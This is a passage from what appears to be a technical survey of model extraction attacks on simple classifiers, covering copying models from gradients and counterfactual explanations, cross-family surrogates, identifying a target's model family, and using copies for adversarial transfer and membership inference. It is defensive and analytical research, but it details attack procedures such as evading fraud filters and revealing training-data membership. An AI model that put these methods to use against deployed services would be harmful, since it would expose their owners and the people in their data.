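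In logistic regression, the S-shaped curve makes the gradient steeper near the boundary and flatter far from it. The score $f(x)$ tells the attacker how to correct for this:

$$\nabla f(x)=f(x)\,(1-f(x))\,w\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{\nabla f(x)}{f(x)\,(1-f(x))}$$

For the example target, the score at (0,0) is 0.622 and the gradient is (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.622 × 0.378, or 0.235, gives weights of 2 and −1. The log-odds of the score give the constant, so a single input yields the whole model. Any input works unless its score is too close to 0 or 1 to measure, so the attacker needs no auxiliary data.

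For images with 784 pixels, Milli and colleagues compare one gradient and one prediction with 784 predictions. A gradient query returns more information than a prediction query, since the gradient for such an image contains 784 numbers. An attacker without gradients can estimate one by slightly changing each of the $d$ features in turn, which takes $d$ extra queries. For these models, a gradient mostly saves queries that the attacker could have made anyway.

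Milli and colleagues also used gradients to train surrogates. Their training procedure minimises

$$\ell_J(x)=\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\ell_M(x)$$

where $\ell_M$ measures disagreement between the predictions and $\lambda$ sets its importance. A surrogate of a logistic regression for handwritten digits matched the original's accuracy after one gradient query, about a thousand times fewer queries than with predictions alone. For a small convolutional network on the same digits, gradients cut the number by a factor of about a hundred, from 1,000 to 10. For two larger networks on a harder image dataset, the factor was about ten. The simpler the model, the more the gradients helped. Smoothing them by averaging over noisy copies of the input made practically no difference.

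Gradients make some interpretable models easier to copy, but not all. An attacker can copy Gaussian naive Bayes from two gradients and one score, because the slope of its log-odds along each feature changes linearly with that feature's value. For a model with 30 features, this takes two queries, compared with 61 using scores alone. But a decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and reveals nothing about the cut-offs. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier that reports vote shares also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its gradients are no more useful.

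### Training a surrogate on counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations suit a wider range of targets, because each one gives the attacker a second labelled example close to the decision boundary. In a simple attack from *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020), the attacker sends a batch of inputs, records each label and counterfactual, and trains the surrogate on both the inputs and the counterfactuals. With two classes, the training set is automatically balanced, because each input's counterfactual belongs to the other class.

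They tested the attack on small neural networks trained on three datasets. On Adult, they also varied how much the attacker knew about the data. The ranges in the table cover attackers who did and did not know the network's architecture, and explainers that did and did not use the training data:

| What the attacker knows | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs from the same dataset | 89.0–89.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
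| How each feature is distributed on its own | 86.2–86.5% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Only the range of each feature | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

An attacker with no real records can reach about 93 per cent fidelity using only summary statistics, which a census office might publish. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several counterfactuals for each query.

The comparison with ordinary extraction is less convincing. Aïvodji and colleagues trained a baseline surrogate on 8,059 real inputs using labels alone. Its fidelity was only 81.3 per cent. Its accuracy was 76.1 per cent, almost exactly the share of people in the Adult dataset who earn $50,000 or less, so it had probably learned to predict that income for nearly everyone. On the Default Credit dataset, the baseline's accuracy of 77.9 per cent likewise matches the share of cardholders who did not default. The low fidelity seems more likely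 to come from failed training than from a lack of information in 8,059 labels.

If so, a constant guess would score roughly 81.3 per cent on Adult. The attacker who knows only the feature ranges beats that by less than five points after 1,000 queries, while the one who knows the separate distributions beats it by about twelve. A fairer test would give both attackers the same number of queries and a surrogate that trains properly. *DualCF* comes closer to this, with matching surrogates and equal numbers of starting inputs. On its five datasets, attacks that used counterfactuals did better than those that used only predictions, but the gap narrowed as the number of inputs grew.

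### Why DualCF asks for a second counterfactual

Training on inputs and their counterfactuals together can put the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the hypothetical lender approves an applicant who earns 80,000 and owes 14,000. The nearest application it would refuse has the same debts but an income of 29,999. A surrogate trained on this pair tends to put its boundary halfway between them, at about 55,000, and so refuses heavily indebted applicants whom the lender would approve. The halfway point is too high because the counterfactual lies right beside the true cut-off, while the original input is 50,000 above it.

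In DualCF, the attacker therefore sends the counterfactual back as a new query. If the first counterfactual has an income of 29,999, the nearest approved application has an income of 30,000. The attacker discards the original applicant and trains on the two counterfactuals, whose midpoint is 29,999.5. In general, the two counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the boundary, at about the same distance from it.

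The second counterfactual also corrects for tools that overshoot. Many stop only when the new class reaches a set probability, so the point they return lies some unknown distance past the boundary. For a linear model with weights $w$, the two counterfactuals are

$$c=x_0+a\,w,\qquad c'=x_0-a\,w$$

where $x_0$ is the point at which the shortest path crosses the boundary and $a$ depends on the tool's threshold. The average of $c$ and $c'$ is $x_0$, and their difference is parallel to $w$, so the attacker can draw the boundary without knowing $a$. If the example target's tool requires a probability of 0.6, the query (1,0) leads to (−0.162, 0.581) and then to (0.162, 0.419). Their midpoint is (0, 0.5), which lies on the boundary, and their difference is a multiple of (2, −1).

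This proof applies only to linear models, and *DualCF* tests the method only on neural networks. In those tests, the method had the highest average fidelity when there were few inputs, and its results varied less from run to run. But it needs two requests for each starting input, twice as many as an attack that uses only the first counterfactual.

The method also needs counterfactuals in both directions. A lender has an obvious reason to explain refusals, but little reason to tell approved applicants what would get them refused. If the service explains only refusals, the attacker can start from a refused applicant and get a nearby approval, but not the second counterfactual. They could still use ordinary label queries to search for the other side of the boundary, starting from a point already close to it.

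## Copying a model with a different kind of model

An attacker has to choose a model family for the surrogate. AUTOLYCUS and CUTPURSE always use the target's own family, for example training a decision tree to copy a decision tree. Magara and colleagues list this match as one of the conditions on their results. But an attacker may not know the target's family, or may want a different kind of model, such as a decision tree small enough to read.

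Research on this subject uses the word "transfer" in three senses. Oksuz and colleagues use "transferability" to mean that the AUTOLYCUS attack works on several families of target. In knowledge transfer, one model is trained to imitate another, which may belong to a different family. In adversarial transfer, an input altered to make the copy misclassify it also makes the target misclassify it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, study both knowledge transfer and adversarial transfer, and distinguish them in a footnote. This section concerns knowledge transfer to a cross-family surrogate, a copy that belongs to a different family than the target.

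### The approximation gap

A cross-family surrogate may keep disagreeing with its target however many queries the attacker makes, because no model in the surrogate's family behaves exactly like the target. The disagreement that remains for the best possible member of the family is the approximation gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Pr_x\bigl(g(x)\neq f(x)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the target, $\mathcal{G}$ is the surrogate's family, and $x$ is a random test input.

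Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, with features $x$ and $y$ each running from 0 to 1. The target is a tree that approves an input if exactly one feature is above one half. This exclusive-or rule takes four leaves, one for each quarter of the square. The tree rejects the bottom-left and top-right quarters and approves the other two.

A logistic regression has to divide the square with a straight line. A copy that approves everything agrees with the tree on half the square. The best linear copy refuses inputs in the bottom-left corner, below the line $x+y=2/3$, and approves the rest. In that corner, the tree refuses inputs in 7/36 of the whole square and approves them in 1/36, so agreement rises by 6/36, to two thirds. A linear copy of this tree will therefore be wrong on at least a third of inputs, however many queries it is trained on.

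Suppose the target is linear, with boundary $x=y$, and the surrogate is a tree. The tree can test only one feature at a time, so it must approximate the sloping line with a staircase. It can divide the range of $x$ into $n$ equal strips and, within each strip, set a cut-off for $y$ at the height where the line crosses the middle of the strip. The tree then has $2n$ leaves. In each strip it disagrees with the target on two triangles with a total area of $1/(4n^2)$, which adds up to $1/(4n)$ over all the strips. The disagreement is therefore 2.5 per cent with 20 leaves and 0.25 per cent with 200.

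A tree can therefore get as close to a line as the attacker likes, although a line can't get close to an exclusive-or tree. The staircase needs many more leaves as features are added. For three features and the boundary $z=(x+y)/2$, it needs a seven-by-seven grid of columns, or 98 leaves, to reduce the disagreement to 2.4 per cent. The attacker also has to make enough queries to place all those cut-offs.

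Other pairs of families have no gap. A nearest-neighbour surrogate with $k=1$ can reproduce a straight boundary exactly by storing two points that mirror each other across it. The two counterfactuals that a DualCF attacker gets from a linear model mirror each other in this way. For categorical features, a logistic regression with a yes-or-no variable for each value can match any naive Bayes model with two classes. If the attacker instead numbers the categories from 1 to 4, the logistic regression has only one weight for the feature. A gap then appears because the log-odds must change by the same amount at each step of the numbering.

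### What the gap costs in practice

How closely a cross-family copy matches the original depends on the inputs used to test it. A linear copy of the hypothetical lender's tree might ignore debt and refuse everyone who earns under 30,000. It would then disagree with the tree only on low earners with debts of 10,000 or less. If the form accepts incomes up to 100,000 and debts up to 50,000, these cases make up 6 per cent of uniformly drawn inputs. In the earlier example, however, a fifth of the lender's actual applicants earned under 30,000, and three quarters of those had small debts, so the linear copy would disagree with the tree on 15 per cent of actual applicants. A copy that approves everybody would disagree on only 5 per cent of them.

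On real data, the gap is often small because good models tend to agree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that many real-world tasks have several models that predict about equally well but rely on different features or structures. If two models are each right on at least 98 per cent of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4 per cent. The decision tree, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour targets that Oksuz and colleagues trained on the crop data all exceed that accuracy. Copying one of them with another of these families would therefore leave a gap of less than four points on the test data.

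By comparison, when Magara and colleagues used AUTOLYCUS to copy decision trees trained on crop data with other decision trees, the copies disagreed with their targets on 22.4 per cent of test inputs. On an easy task, poorly chosen queries may reduce a copy's agreement with its target far more than choosing the wrong model family does.

A gap can also make it harder to find the best copy the family allows. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) deals with this problem for decision trees copied from classifiers built on BERT, a neural language model. It bounds the number of examples needed when the tree cannot fit all the labels.

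The standard bounds for random queries show how large the effect can be. Suppose the surrogate's family contains $|\mathcal{G}|$ candidate models, and the attacker wants a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If one candidate matches the target exactly, then

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{\delta}$$

queries are enough to find a copy that disagrees with the target on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If no candidate matches, the corresponding number for getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one is

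$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{G}|}{\delta}$$

For a million candidates, 95 per cent confidence and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the first formula gives about 840 queries and the second about 87,500. These are worst-case guarantees, and an attacker may well succeed with far fewer. But they suggest that 1,000 queries can produce a more accurate copy when the surrogate's family contains the target.

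### Early experiments with handwritten digits

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues measured copying between different kinds of model. They trained five target models on 50,000 images of handwritten digits: a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Like logistic regression, a linear support vector machine separates classes with flat boundaries, but it places them to leave a wide margin on either side.

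The attacker held 100 other images and received only labels. To copy a target, the attacker did the following:

1. Query the target on the 100 images and train a provisional surrogate.
2. For each image, work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the surrogate's score for the target's label.
3. Make a new image by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this score.
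4. Query the new images, add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat.

Papernot and colleagues tried two refinements. One periodically reverses the direction of the shifts. The other limits how many new images the attacker makes in later rounds, which reduces the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600. The table gives the percentage of test labels on which surrogate and target agreed:

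| Surrogate | Neural network target | Logistic regression target | Support vector machine target | Decision tree target | Nearest-neighbour target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, basic method | 78.0 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| Neural network, reversed shifts | 89.3 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
| Neural network, reversed shifts and fewer queries | 82.9 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 48.6 | 82.5 |
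| Logistic regression, basic method | 64.9 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 38.4 | 70.7 |
| Logistic regression, reversed shifts | 69.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 34.1 | 71.0 |
| Logistic regression, reversed shifts and fewer queries | 67.9 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 41.9 | 70.9 |

The decision tree was the hardest target to copy. Neural network copies matched it on 49 to 63 per cent of labels, compared with 77 to 89 per cent for the other targets. Logistic regression copies matched it on only 34 to 42 per cent. Always guessing the same one of the ten digits would match about 10 per cent, so even the logistic regressions had learned something from the tree.

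Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree was hard to copy because it is not differentiable (its output jumps instead of changing smoothly). That can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either, and the neural networks copied it about as well as they copied the other targets.

The approximation gap doesn't explain all of these results either. A logistic regression can represent another logistic regression perfectly, yet the best such copy disagreed with its target on 16 per cent of labels. A neural network, though a different kind of model, disagreed with the same target on only 11 per cent. The choice of queries and the training must therefore account for much of the error.

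Support vector machine surrogates matched the support vector machine target on 79.8 per cent of labels, but matched the logistic regression and neural network targets on only about 12 per cent, hardly better than a constant guess. A linear support vector machine and a logistic regression both compute ten linear scores and pick the highest, so each can represent the other's labels exactly. Logistic regression surrogates copied the support vector machine with up to 82.2 per cent agreement. The support vector machine surrogate's failure to copy the logistic regression must therefore come from how it was trained or from its queries, which used a different rule for shifting the images.

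Papernot and colleagues did not train any tree surrogates, and their method for making new images would not work with one because it relies on derivatives. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a tree surrogate would have copied the target tree any better.

Shi, Sagduyu and Grushin reported a similar imbalance for text classifiers in 2017. Deep networks copied naive Bayes and support vector machines well, but those simpler models copied a deep network less well.

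### Trees against neural networks as surrogates

Khouna and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether the surrogate's family matters. They wanted strong rivals for their own Tree Reconstruction Attack, so they ran two attacks that train surrogates on counterfactuals, DualCF and the simpler attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, with three surrogates for each target tree:

- a decision tree with the software's default settings
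- a decision tree with the target's exact settings, such as its maximum depth
- a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each

The attacker could make 50 queries per node in the target tree. Khouna and colleagues checked fidelity after every 20 queries, using 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the input space, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

The neural network did worse than the trees, whichever attack supplied its training data. Again with every attack, it did worse than forest surrogates when the target was a random forest trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the boundaries. Trees and forests both divide the input space with cuts parallel to the axes, so a surrogate of the same kind already produces boundaries of the right shape.

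Knowing the target's settings, however, did not help. The tree with default settings usually did about as well as the one with the target's settings, and sometimes better. Copying a limit on depth, for instance, can slow the surrogate's progress towards very high fidelity. This supports Oksuz and colleagues' assumption that an attacker needs to know only the target's model type, not its architecture.

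The comparison used one small network with default training settings. A larger or better-trained network might have come closer, so the results don't show how much of the small network's deficit is an approximation gap. They show that an attacker who trains standard software on a tree's answers has good reason to use a tree for the copy.

Surrogates usually did better with counterfactuals from DiCE, a heuristic search tool, than with the nearest possible ones. Khouna and colleagues think this is because DiCE's examples are more varied and do not all lie right beside the decision boundary. The nearest counterfactuals are more useful to attacks such as the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which exploit the fact that no closer counterfactual exists.

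### Simple copies of random forests

People also copy models across families to understand them. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) fits a decision tree to the predictions of any classifier, using the same kind of access as an attacker. The change of family is meant to make the copy easier to read than the original.

Random forests are often copied with a single decision tree. Any forest is equivalent to some tree, so a tree that can grow as large as necessary has no approximation gap. But that tree may be far too large to read, and limiting its size reintroduces the gap.

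In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) used 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulations to compare 12 methods of replacing a forest with something simpler. Several of the methods use what they call oracle coaching, training an ordinary interpretable model on the forest's predictions. An attacker could do the same, but other methods, such as selecting the forest's most representative tree, need access to the forest itself.

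No method was best for every purpose, but inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest, was the strongest overall for classification. Two kinds of decision tree trained by oracle coaching were useful alternatives, and they are more relevant to an attacker who can only send queries.

For regression, where the forest predicts a number, SLIM was the strongest general method. It fits a small linear model in each leaf of a tree. A single linear model was a simpler option when it performed about as well. Mairhöfer and colleagues did not use linear models for classification, so their study doesn't show how well a logistic regression would copy a forest's labels.

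A classifier built like SLIM could copy both targets in the unit-square examples. It could reproduce the line $x=y$ with one linear model and no splits. For the exclusive-or tree, it could split at $x=1/2$ and draw a horizontal line at $y=1/2$ in each half, approving points above the line in one half and below it in the other. An attacker who doesn't know whether a target is linear or a tree could therefore try a model that combines the two.

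Mairhöfer and colleagues also warn that a copy can reproduce the forest's predictions while relying on different features. A competitor who copies a lender's forest with a small tree may get a useful classifier but a misleading account of how the lender makes decisions. For example, if income and rent are closely related among the test applicants, a tree that tests rent could agree with a forest that uses income. The tree would then misclassify applicants with high incomes and low rents.

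### Can an attacker identify the family?

Oksuz and colleagues claim that an expert could work out the model family during retraining, and they cite Papernot and colleagues in support. But Papernot and colleagues designed their attack to work without knowing the family and did not try to identify it.

The simplest way to identify the target's model family is the extract-and-test approach of Tramèr and colleagues, which picks the candidate family whose surrogate agrees best with the target. In the digit experiments, neural networks were the best surrogates for the neural network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine, so an attacker using this approach would have wrongly concluded that all three were neural networks.

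*Cracking black-box models* develops this approach into a method for identifying families. The attacker queries the target on random inputs spread uniformly over the plausible range of each feature and trains one surrogate per family. If the target returns only labels, the attacker compares the surrogates by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

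Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two models assigned labels independently, each with its usual label frequencies. Kappa corrects for the high fidelity that a constant guess can achieve. A copy of the lender's tree that approves everybody has a kappa of zero. The earlier copy that reproduced 45 of the 50 refusals has a kappa of 0.57, although its fidelity is one percentage point lower.

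In one example where the target was a decision tree, the tree surrogate had the highest kappa, at 0.90. The nearest neighbours surrogate also did well, but logistic regression and naive Bayes did much worse because separating the classes required a curved boundary.

The queries are spread uniformly because model families differ most where the target had little training data. Where examples are plentiful, different models tend to learn similar boundaries. Elsewhere, a tree extends its last cut-off in a straight line, while a nearest-neighbour classifier follows whichever stored examples are closest. In *Family and Prejudice*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues use agreement between models, especially in sparse regions, to build a new taxonomy of learning techniques.

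An attacker who can send only a few queries therefore faces a trade-off. Uniform queries are good for telling model families apart, but many of them describe inputs that no real customer would send. AUTOLYCUS keeps its queries closer to real examples, where several families may fit the target's answers equally well. This ambiguity need not matter to an attacker who only wants to copy the target's behaviour on ordinary inputs, because any family that fits well on those inputs is good enough.

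The family matters much more for exact attacks, since equation solving is useless against a tree and path finding is useless against a logistic regression. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Sniffer*, demonstrate a tool that identifies the type of model so that the attacker can choose a suitable attack. It runs four tests in order:

1. It changes one feature by a fixed step and checks whether the score stays the same. If this happens often enough, it classifies the target as a tree or forest.
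2. It gives a feature an enormous value and then changes it again. If the score hardly moves, it classifies the target as a kernel model, which scores an input by its similarity to stored examples.
3. It tries to solve for the weights of a linear model. If one set of weights fits all the answers, it classifies the target as linear.
4. It tests for different types of neural network by checking which type of surrogate produces altered inputs that fool the target most often.

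The tool does not cover all the families discussed here. A nearest-neighbour classifier that reports vote shares would probably pass the first test and be identified as a tree, because its score also stays constant between jumps. The tool has no separate test for naive Bayes. Ma and colleagues give no success rates. The first three tests also depend on prediction scores. If the attacker sees only labels, small changes to the input usually leave the output of all these models unchanged, so the attacker would learn very little from the first test.

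An attacker who sees only labels can examine the shape of the boundary instead. With the lender's model, they could search for the income cut-off at debts of 14,000, 20,000 and 26,000. Each search takes about 17 queries if incomes run up to 100,000. The lender's tree gives a cut-off of 30,000 every time, whereas a logistic regression that gives weight to both features would give three different, equally spaced cut-offs. Unequal spacing would rule out a model that is linear in income and debt, but it could come from naive Bayes, nearest neighbours or a larger tree. Three equal cut-offs don't prove that the model is a tree, because a logistic regression that ignores debt would also produce them. To rule that out, the attacker can repeat the search at a debt of 5,000, where the lender's tree has no cut-off because it approves every income.

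## What carries over from the copy to the original model

A competitor who only wants a free loan-scoring model can stop once the copy predicts well on ordinary applicants. Other attackers may use the copy to find inputs that fool the target, the names of people in its training data, or its decision about a particular person. High fidelity helps with each of these goals but doesn't guarantee success.

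### Altered inputs

Someone who wants to get past a fraud filter can practise on a copy, where failed attempts cost nothing and alert nobody, and then send only the finished input to the target. This works only if the input fools the target too (adversarial transfer). If $A$ is the set of altered inputs and $x$ is the original version of $x'$, the transfer rate is

$$T=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x'\in A}\mathbf{1}\bigl(f(x')\neq f(x)\bigr)$$

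Some papers count every altered input in $A$, and others count only those that fooled the surrogate.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues measured how often images that fooled one classifier of handwritten digits also fooled another. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. Images that fooled one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94 per cent of the time. For neural networks, the lowest rate was 49 per cent.

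They then trained one model from each family on the same 50,000 images. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying between 47 and 89 per cent of the altered images, depending on which model the attacker had used to make them. The neural network misclassified between 1 and 38 per cent. Logistic regression was a good model for making the altered images, as those made with it fooled the tree 87 per cent of the time.

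These models all learned from the true labels, so the rates do not measure how well an extracted copy would work. To test extracted copies, Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained logistic regression surrogates with 800 queries to each classifier, and images altered using these surrogates fooled Amazon's model 96 per cent of the time and Google's 89 per cent.

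Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain when to expect such results. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's. An attacker who can change an input by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves it in the direction that raises $\hat\ell$ fastest. For small changes, the target's loss then rises by about

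$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is to its inputs and on how well the gradients line up.

The earlier logistic regression has weights $(2,-1)$ and a constant of 0.5. If a copy has weights $(1.8,-1.1)$ and the same constant, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is 0.996, so an attack computed on the copy is almost as effective against the target as one computed on the target itself. Starting from $(1,0)$, the attacker has to move the input by 1.090 to change the copy's label. That leaves the target's log-odds at 0.07, just short of changing its label. A move of 1.13 in the same direction changes both labels. This is why Demontis and colleagues use the largest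 change the attacker is allowed to make, rather than the smallest one that changes the copy's label.

High fidelity is weak evidence that the copy's gradient points in the same direction as the target's. Suppose every real applicant pays exactly a third of their income in rent. If the target uses only income and the copy uses only rent, the two can agree on every real applicant even though their gradients are at right angles. A refused applicant who overstates their rent on the form may change the copy's decision to approval, but the target's decision will stay the same.

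A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on different data. An unstable surrogate leads the attacker to weaknesses that the target may not share. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attacks transferred better on average from simpler surrogates, whose training penalised large weights to keep them smooth. These surrogates learned to tell eights from nines using images the target had never seen, without querying the target. Training on a fifth of the images worked about as well as training on all of them. An attacker who already has labelled data from the right domain may therefore not need to copy the target to craft such attacks.

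Trees have zero gradients almost everywhere, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but attacks crafted on smoother models can still fool them. Demontis and colleagues found a tree in a random forest that separated eights from nines by testing whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 and changed nearly every other pixel too, so it was likely to cross some cut-off on each path through the tree. Random forests were much harder to fool on Android malware, where the attacker could add only a few features to each app.

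### Transfer on tabular data

The digit results are old, and pixels are easier to alter than most entries on a loan form. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (*Foe for Fraud*, 2025) tested transfer on credit card transactions. They altered fraudulent transactions until a logistic regression accepted 36 that it had previously caught. A random forest trained on the same data also accepted 34 of these (94 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 99 per cent. The attack also shifted every feature by 2.2, moving one from −2.1 to −4.3, and most of the features were statistical composites that a fraudster could not set directly.

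In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) altered inputs only in ways that followed each dataset's rules, so related features stayed consistent. The table gives the percentage of positive cases that two tree-based targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees, while VIME and STG are neural networks.

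| Model attacked first | Credit, random forest | Credit, XGBoost | Phishing, random forest | Phishing, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered inputs) | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| Random forest | 27.5 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| XGBoost | 39.2 | 10.3 | 78.8 | 16.3 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 |
| STG | 55.4 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 |

On the credit data, inputs that the attacker prepared on VIME, a neural network, were more effective against the random forest than an attack on the forest itself. On the phishing data, VIME was a poor surrogate for the forest. So a surrogate from a similar model family is not always the best choice, and a surrogate's success on one dataset does not reliably predict its success on another.

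Results from 2026 support using simple surrogates and simple attacks. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), attacks prepared on a logistic regression surrogate fooled language-model classifiers 50.5 per cent of the time on average, and those prepared on XGBoost 50.1 per cent. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) finds that malware inputs prepared on a neural network carry over better to a random forest when the attacker changes them in a single step, because repeated refinement fits the input to quirks of the surrogate. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports an average success rate of 41 per cent for attacks prepared on one neural network and tried on a range of intrusion detectors.

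If the service returns counterfactual explanations, an attacker has less need for a copy to find nearby inputs with a different label, because each counterfactual is already one.

### Who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a person's record was in the training data. If the target model predicts who has a certain disease and was trained only on patients at one clinic, a positive result reveals that the person was treated there.

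Many membership inference attacks rely on a model's tendency to be more confident about records it was trained on. When the service returns only labels, the attacker can gradually alter a record and measure how much change it takes to flip the label. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) states that training records take more change to flip than other records. The method in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) takes about 10,000 queries per person.

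Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, reduce this cost by copying the target once and running all the membership tests on the copy. The attacker starts with real records amounting to about a tenth of the training set and proceeds as follows:

1. Make several copies of each record and randomly flip some of the features, as in AUTOLYCUS but without explanations.
2. Keep the new records about which the current surrogate is least certain.
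3. Narrow these down to a varied selection, and then to those closest to records that the surrogate still gets wrong.
4. Query the target on the remaining records, add the labels to the training set and retrain.
5. When the budget runs out, measure how far each person's record lies from the surrogate's decision boundary and compare the distance with a threshold.

The attacker sets the threshold using random inputs and the surrogate alone. (The paper's formula counts records *below* the threshold as members, the reverse of the usual rule.)

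Oksuz and colleagues tested LoMime on data about places visited, purchases and hospital stays. The last two columns show how often the membership test gave the right answer:

| Dataset | Queries | Fidelity | Test run on the copy | Test run on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.7% |
| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
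| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Texas Hospital | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Texas Hospital | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

The best copies of the Location and Purchase models revealed who was in the original training data about as well as the originals did. Testing one person directly takes 10,000 queries, so making a copy with a million queries takes fewer queries overall for anyone who wants to test more than 100 people. For the Location model, copying takes fewer queries when testing more than ten people.

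Other attacks need fewer queries, however. OSLO needs one query per person. If the service returns explanations, *XposedMIA* (2026) needs a small calibration set and one explanation per person, and no copy. A simpler test gets one label per record from the target and guesses "member" if the label is correct. The Texas model was right on nearly all its training records but only 51 per cent of other records. If half the people tested were members, this test would be right about 74 per cent of the time, less than three points below LoMime with a million queries. On the other two datasets, LoMime's advantage over the test is about 18 points.

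Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted the small neural networks they targeted, which makes membership easier to detect. There is less evidence for simple models. *Marich* (2023), which describes the extraction method that LoMime builds on, also ran membership tests on extracted models, including one extracted from a logistic regression. In most of these tests, Marich's copies gave results closer to the target's than copies made by rival methods did.

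A small decision tree should reveal little about its training data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the information a tree holds about that data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of yes-or-no features. The hypothetical lender's tree has three leaves, and thousands of different sets of loan records could have produced it, so even an exact copy would not show whether a particular applicant's record was in the training data.

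A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single record reveals much more about its training records, and so does a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=1$, which always gives a stored record its own label. But a copy inherits this weakness only if it reproduces the small regions around individual records. Copies made with 1,000 queries often disagree with their targets on a quarter of test inputs, so they probably miss most of these regions.

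### One person's decision

A copy with a fidelity of 95 per cent disagrees with the original model on one applicant in twenty, and the figure does not show which applicants those are. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that the problem is more basic, because many different copies can fit the original's answers to a limited number of queries.

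Researchers trained neural networks on three US census tasks and copied each network twice, once with an attack called Knockoff Nets and once with a standard prediction-based attack. To explore alternative copies, they made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off 1 to 10 per cent of its units. With Knockoff Nets, fidelity to the original network stayed above 91 per cent on all three tasks. With the standard attack, it was mostly above 85 per cent on the income task and higher on the other two.

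On the income task, with at most 3 per cent of units switched off, the most divergent variant's predictions differed from those of the copy it came from for 8 to 10 per cent of people. The figure was 4 to 5 per cent on the employment task and close to zero on the third task, predicting whether someone had moved house. The variants could also differ in how they treated Black and white people, especially on the income task.

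These conflicts are between surrogates, not between a surrogate and the target. Their size is unsurprising, because with two classes, two surrogates that each disagree with the target on 9 per cent of people can disagree with each other on up to 18 per cent.

Baltz and colleagues also report that between 20 and 100 per cent of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one variant. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each setting had 5,000 variants. If each variant had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a person's label, 99.3 per cent of people would get at least one conflicting prediction.

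Switching off units has no direct equivalent in the four simple families, but random tie-breaking in tree-learning software has a similar effect. An attacker who trains 50 trees, as in AUTOLYCUS, needs no further queries to check where they disagree. For the other three families, the ambiguity comes from the choice of queries and training settings, and it disappears when the attacker can solve for the target exactly.

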